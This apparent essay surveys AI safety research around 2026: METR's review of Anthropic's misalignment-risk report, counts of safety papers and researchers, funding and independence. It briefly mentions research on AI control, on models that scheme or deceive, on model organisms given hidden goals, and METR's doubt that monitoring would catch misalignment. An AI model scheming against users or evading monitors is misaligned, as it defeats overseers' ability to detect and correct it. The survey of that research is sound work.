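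The best evidence about Anthropic comes from METR, the non-profit that grew out of the research centre Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. In October 2026 it reviewed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its alignment training, the kind of work Leike had joined the company to do.

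If METR is right, it is hard to tell how much of the safety of Anthropic's models so far comes from the work of its alignment staff and how much comes from the models' limited abilities, a protection that will disappear as the models improve. Alignment staff could reply that their research is meant for those later models and can be valuable before anyone depends on it. But METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

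Anthropic showed METR examples that it left out of the public version of its report. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a university researcher relying on the published report would probably have judged the monitoring too favourably.

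## What became of independent academic alignment research

University research on AI safety has grown many times over since researchers began leaving the centres for the labs. Most of the new work comes from computer scientists with no known connection to a safety organisation or funder. They mainly study questions that anyone can investigate with a freely available model, and very few academics now work on some of the questions FHI began with.

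### Safety papers at the main conferences

The best measure of the growth is a classification of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three leading machine-learning conferences: ICLR, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). A small team published it in July 2026. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort each paper into one of four classes, based on its title and abstract: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class covered risks from the most advanced systems and from misaligned ones.

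| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, probably because papers that researchers had begun after ChatGPT's release were reaching the conferences by then.

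Some of the rise may reflect a change in vocabulary. Training on human feedback was a safety project when Christiano and Leike worked on it in 2017, and it is now a normal step in building a chatbot. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 457 are about alignment training, and some of these may only describe ways to make a chatbot more helpful. The team did not score each paper's relevance to existential risk because it found that language models judged this badly. Bostrom or Russell might consider much less than 8.3% of the 2026 papers to be about the subject they started.

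The team also searched the affiliations and acknowledgements of about 2,300 of the safety papers for the names of safety organisations, training fellowships and funders. It found such names in five of the nine papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 it could check from 2026. The organised safety community therefore published 30 times as many papers, but its share fell from 56% to 16%.

The other 804 papers from 2026 are not all academic. The team searched for a fixed list of names, so a paper by engineers at a technology company missing from the list would count as having no tie. The team also estimates that it missed about a tenth of affiliations. But a paper that a doctoral student wrote during a MATS fellowship counts as tied, even though she belongs to a university.

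MATS led the most safety papers, with 48, followed by Mila, a Montreal institute that several universities share, with 46, and Google DeepMind, with 42. The team's method favoured MATS and Mila. It credited a fellowship programme that appeared only in the acknowledgements, and sometimes credited Mila when its members had only co-written or mentored a paper, but it credited a company only if the company's own staff had led the work. Counting every paper with at least one affiliated author puts the companies ahead, with 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

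Those three figures add up to 232, or about 10% of the safety papers, and the true share is lower if any papers had authors from more than one lab. So roughly nine in ten safety papers at the conferences have no author from a frontier lab and pass the basic test of independence. That is a much larger share than supporters of the supply account would expect.

However, a lot of alignment research doesn't appear at the conferences, and this is probably true of more of the labs' work than of the universities'. Academics need conference papers to get jobs, whereas Anthropic often publishes on its own website. Safety researchers outside the labs also write many workshop papers, preprints and blog posts. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of the field's history up to June 2026, the count of safety preprints rises from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. The conferences accepted 744 safety papers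 in 2025, about a fifth as many, although the two counts use different definitions of safety.

The gap is widest in the newest subjects. Researchers on AI control assume that a model may be working against its users and design checks to catch it. Others build "model organisms" by deliberately giving models a fault, such as a hidden goal, to study. Anthropic and non-profits such as Redwood Research have published a good deal on both, but the classification found only nine conference papers on control and five on model organisms. The labs' true share of alignment research must be higher than one in ten, though nobody has measured it.

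### How many people do the work

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put technical safety research at about 300 full-time equivalents. The same author's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the figure at about 600. Governance and other non-technical work grew from about 100 to 500 over the same three years.

The 2025 estimate comes from a list of organisations with a staff figure for each. Sorting the technical ones by type of employer gives roughly this split:

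| Employer | Full-time equivalents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profits and independent groups | 275 | METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research |
| Universities | 135 | CHAI, Stanford, Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT |
| Frontier labs | 85 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Other companies | 80 | Goodfire, Conjecture |
| Government | 50 | UK AI Security Institute |

The figures are rough. The list includes one non-profit, Apart Research, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It still shows 15 people in Krueger's group at Cambridge, although he moved to Montreal in 2024. A member of CHAI replied that the centre had about 18 technical safety researchers, not 10, and that many Chinese groups were missing.

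The labs' figure is the least reliable. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted 373 safety staff at four AI companies, about 3.4% of their workforce, according to Mentat. Mentat says OpenAI reportedly had about 200 of them, whereas the 2025 list includes 15 technical researchers there. Olson's count may include people who moderate content or write policy, so the two are not directly comparable. But if all 373 did comparable research, those companies would employ about two-fifths of the field's technical staff, not the one-seventh that the list suggests. Olson called investment in safety roles "a rounding error" beside the spending on more powerful systems. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, mostly in other kinds of work.

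The estimate is also a poor guide to how fast the field grew in its early years. It assumes that each organisation always had its present staff, so it gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers from 2010, years before the company hired its first. Its author conceded to a critic that the resulting figure of about 50 people for 2015 was too high. The 2022 estimate at least described its own year, but it also had errors. A reader noticed that it counted one of its five CFI researchers again under CSER.

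The list almost certainly includes far too few academics, since the 135 on it can't have written most of the 804 papers without a known tie that ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026. It covers groups that describe their work as AI safety, so it omits professors who spend only a third of their time on the subject or who call it reliability research. Academic safety research now seems to consist of a small community that formed around the centres and a much larger number of machine-learning researchers who have taken up some of its subjects.

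China is another large omission. Concordia AI, a research organisation that follows Chinese AI safety, counted 57 papers on the safety of the most advanced AI systems in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, but it is unclear how much funding reaches independent researchers.

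A better count may come from MATS, which in spring 2026 paid a contractor to find every AI safety organisation and estimate its staff and spending. The contractor expected MATS to publish the results later that year. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), the contractor's notes on the project, explains why counting is hard. One man held senior positions at four companies on the list. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit, manages expenses for 26 research groups, so adding its budget to theirs would count some money twice.

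The field has a greater shortage of supervisors than of recruits. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people may finish technical training fellowships in 2026, several times the 2025 estimate of the number of technical researchers. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that there were too few senior researchers available to supervise junior ones, which made employers extremely selective. When a professor such as Anca Dragan leaves for a lab, her university loses a supervisor as well as a researcher. Lab researchers make up for part of this loss by mentoring fellows, but those fellows then learn which problems matter from a company's employee.

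### What universities and companies study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, including MIT and Berkeley. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

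The universities published 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies published 1,527, but the companies' papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. These totals depend heavily on a few papers. The database omitted about 13,000 citations of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. A paper may also be widely cited because the product it describes is popular.

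The companies concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release. An earlier review, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), collected 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues used its dataset and broadly confirmed its findings about the companies' priorities. They say that only academics now research ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats job applicants differently by race.

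They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with harms to people who use AI systems:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 |

The universities published a little over twice as many papers as the companies. Relative to their output, they paid more attention than the companies to medicine and misinformation, but only about half as much to false statements and coding errors. Together, such subjects made up 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. Strauss and colleagues criticise the companies for this small share, but academics with no product to protect did only slightly better. None of the papers examined addiction to chatbots or people's relationships with them.

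Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology, which they trace partly to Bostrom's institute, FHI, and to CHAI. In their view, people who expect a catastrophe from the model itself pay less attention to what happens when millions use it. They say the ideology spread through company research first and reached universities later, but FHI hired safety researchers years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. If they are right about its influence, the centres did pass their ideas on to the companies, and research on everyday harms suffered somewhat as a result. But a company has a reason not to publish evidence that its chatbot is addictive, whatever its staff think about existential risk, and their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

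### How independent the academic work is

Most academic safety papers have no authors employed by AI labs, but lab researchers co-write some of those that universities lead. Google DeepMind staff co-wrote 65 conference papers that the company did not lead, under 3% of the total. Strauss and colleagues were surprised by how few papers the companies they studied had written with universities. Houssard found that mixed teams lean towards industry's questions, but also that their papers and shared code are more successful than those of purely academic teams, which gives academics a reason to want lab co-authors.

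Short placements also make it harder to say who is independent. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a new Anthropic Residency, which pays established technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months. A professor on such a placement would fail the employment test for that period, even if she kept her university post. Anthropic also has a fellowship for people earlier in their careers. A fellow may choose a good question and answer it honestly, but the work fails the money test, and some fellows will be hoping for a job at the company.

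Labs also give some academics free credits to run experiments on their models. These credits are a gift in kind, so the work is not fully independent of lab funding. But anyone can buy the same access, and a researcher who lost the credits could use a grant to finish the study.

The field relies on Open Philanthropy, but less broadly than critics sometimes suggest. The acknowledgements of 120 conference papers name Open Philanthropy, compared with ten for the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, and eight for the Future of Life Institute. Those 120 papers are a fifth of the papers with a known tie to a safety organisation or funder, but only about 5% of all the safety papers. Academics outside the safety community must mostly have had other support, such as government grants and university salaries.

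*A Genealogy of AI Safety* shows government money overtaking philanthropy around 2023. It attributes about $159 million to the UK AI Security Institute, $74 million to ARIA, a British government research agency, and smaller sums to bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union. These figures overstate what reached academics, since most of the $159 million was the £100 million budget of the British taskforce that became the institute. The comparison with philanthropy is also doubtful, because the dataset lists $177 million in individual Open Philanthropy grants since the field began, which is less than Transformer counted from the same funder since January 2024.

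Even funders that are separate from the labs may depend on the labs' success. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to safety funding if the value of Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs fell by 80%. Chen lists lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation among the donors exposed to such a fall, and suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, have also invested heavily in AI. A researcher funded by these donors has no duty to any lab, but her funding could shrink if the labs failed, and a public warning from her that lowered the labs' value would slightly hurt her donors too.

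Few academics have the access they need to study unreleased models, and the subjects of the conference papers reflect this. Interpretability is the largest subject, with 657 papers, and attacks on models and defences against them account for several hundred more. Researchers can study all of these on models that anyone can download. Only 55 papers test for dangerous capabilities and only 34 study models that scheme or deceive, although the labs consider both very important. Some of the difference is because those subjects are new. But a finding that a small open model cannot plan a cyberattack is much less useful to a government than the same finding about OpenAI's next model.

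Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities cannot compete with companies in building the most advanced systems and should instead evaluate and curate knowledge. One advantage universities have in this role is that professors with permanent posts can publish unfavourable results without losing their jobs. But evaluators need access to the models they judge, and Chesterman and Loy write that universities find it increasingly hard to examine or reproduce the companies' models.

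Strauss and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which companies would give accredited outsiders privacy-protected records of what their AI products do, with details of the model version behind each record. Academics would receive limited samples, auditors would see more if they signed confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand anything. Researchers could then check, for instance, whether a chatbot that tries to keep people talking also pushes them towards extreme views. The records would come from products already in use, so researchers could not use them to find out whether an unreleased model schemes.

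Greater access can also reduce the freedom to publish. Strauss and colleagues write that companies' partnerships with academics typically require the company to approve publication. An auditor bound by confidentiality may find a serious fault and be unable to describe it. Some academics will prefer a weaker open model that they can write about freely.

### What took over the centres' work

GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, about as many as all of FHI had at its peak, and all of them work on AI governance. It moved its main office from Oxford to London that April. According to GovAI, its research team grew from 11 to 17 people during the year. One group studies how companies manage risk, and a "threat modelling" group tries to estimate how criminals or terrorists could use AI.

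Luca Righetti, who started the threat-modelling team, estimated what tests of an AI system's biological skills imply about the chance of an attack. He assumed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and helped them plan its release. Under that assumption, he estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. His figure of 12,000 extra expected deaths a year implies that an average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). Six experts and five people with strong forecasting records reached similar middle estimates, with wide uncertainty. Righetti did not need a lab's permission for this work, but only tests of the models can show whether AI really adds 10 percentage points.

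GovAI's researchers have also questioned company rules, such as OpenAI's, that allow a lab to lower its protections because a competitor has released a riskier model. But GovAI gives companies feedback on their safety frameworks, so it sometimes comments on policies that it has helped to improve. Its named funders in 2025 were Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Four of its five board members work at universities: Toby Ord at Oxford, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge, Jeffrey Ding at George Washington University, and Helen Toner at Georgetown, where she is interim head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner and the fifth member, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, were on OpenAI's board until late 2023.

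Oxford still has a group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Ord works. One of his 2025 papers, which he could write without any lab's help, describes a weakness in rules like those Haydn Belfield proposed, which apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers can now also improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power each time someone uses it. A model trained below the threshold could then perform like one trained above it, and a regulator who looked only at training would miss it.

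Non-profits have taken over much of the technical work. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records 24 new organisations in 2024 and seven in 2025, though it covers recent years in more detail than earlier ones. Many of these organisations have fewer than six people, and some are companies rather than non-profits. One of the larger non-profits is LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal founded in 2025 to build an AI that could oversee other systems without pursuing goals of its own. Some academics work for both a university and a non-profit. Christoph Winter teaches at Cambridge and directs the Institute for Law & AI, whose core team grew from 20 to 28 in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

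A non-profit can hire quickly and pay more than a university, which would have solved several of FHI's problems with Oxford, but it cannot award degrees and rarely offers tenure. Its work can also move into a company. In 2023 Ought, the non-profit where William Saunders worked before OpenAI, created a company called Elicit, sold it the technology that donors had paid for and transferred most of its staff there. Elicit was worth $100 million by early 2025.

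The British government now supports some of the research that Tegmark's group at MIT has promoted. ARIA's $74 million programme aims to produce AI systems whose safety can be proved mathematically, and the AI Security Institute awards grants through its Alignment Project. The 2025 headcount lists only one technical researcher at ARIA because it counts the agency's own staff and not the people it pays elsewhere, so it probably also misses many academics on government grants.

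### Questions with few academics left

FHI's original subject was macrostrategy, the study of which events and choices matter most for humanity's long-term future. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* groups it with agent foundations, value learning and forecasting, and shows the group's share of recorded events falling from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The group stayed roughly the same size, with about six of the nine events in the early period and about five of the 82 in the late one, while the rest of the field grew.

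Agent foundations has declined more. Researchers in this area try to work out mathematically how an ideal decision-maker would behave, for example when reasoning about a world that contains copies of itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had led the work, moved from research to communications and policy in 2024. The 2025 headcount lists only three other organisations in the category, with eight people between them, and none is at a university. The conferences accepted 27 papers on the subject in eight years. Vincent Conitzer's eight-person university group works on the related question of how several AI systems would deal with one another.

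Conference counts understate work in philosophy, because philosophers publish in journals and books. The classification found only two papers on the welfare of AI systems, though Shevlin and other philosophers have written a good deal about it. But universities have also lost many of the people who worked on macrostrategy, such as Drexler and Sandberg. FHI's programme for young researchers, which might have trained their successors, closed before the institute did. CFI is one of the larger groups left, and one of its researchers estimated that only about a quarter of its roughly 25 staff work on questions directly relevant to very advanced AI.

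Value learning, the study of how a machine could work out what people want from their behaviour, has partly merged into mainstream machine learning. Training on human feedback solves a practical version of the problem. Companies can sell good chatbots without solving the harder version that Evans and others worked on at FHI, in which people are mistaken or inconsistent about what they want.

None of these subjects needs much computing power or access to an unreleased model, so universities are at less of a disadvantage here than in most alignment research. The shortage arose partly because funders lost interest in abstract theories of agents once large language models became the most likely route to advanced AI. Philosophy and computer science departments also seldom hire for questions that fall between the two fields, and FHI had been one of the few places that did.
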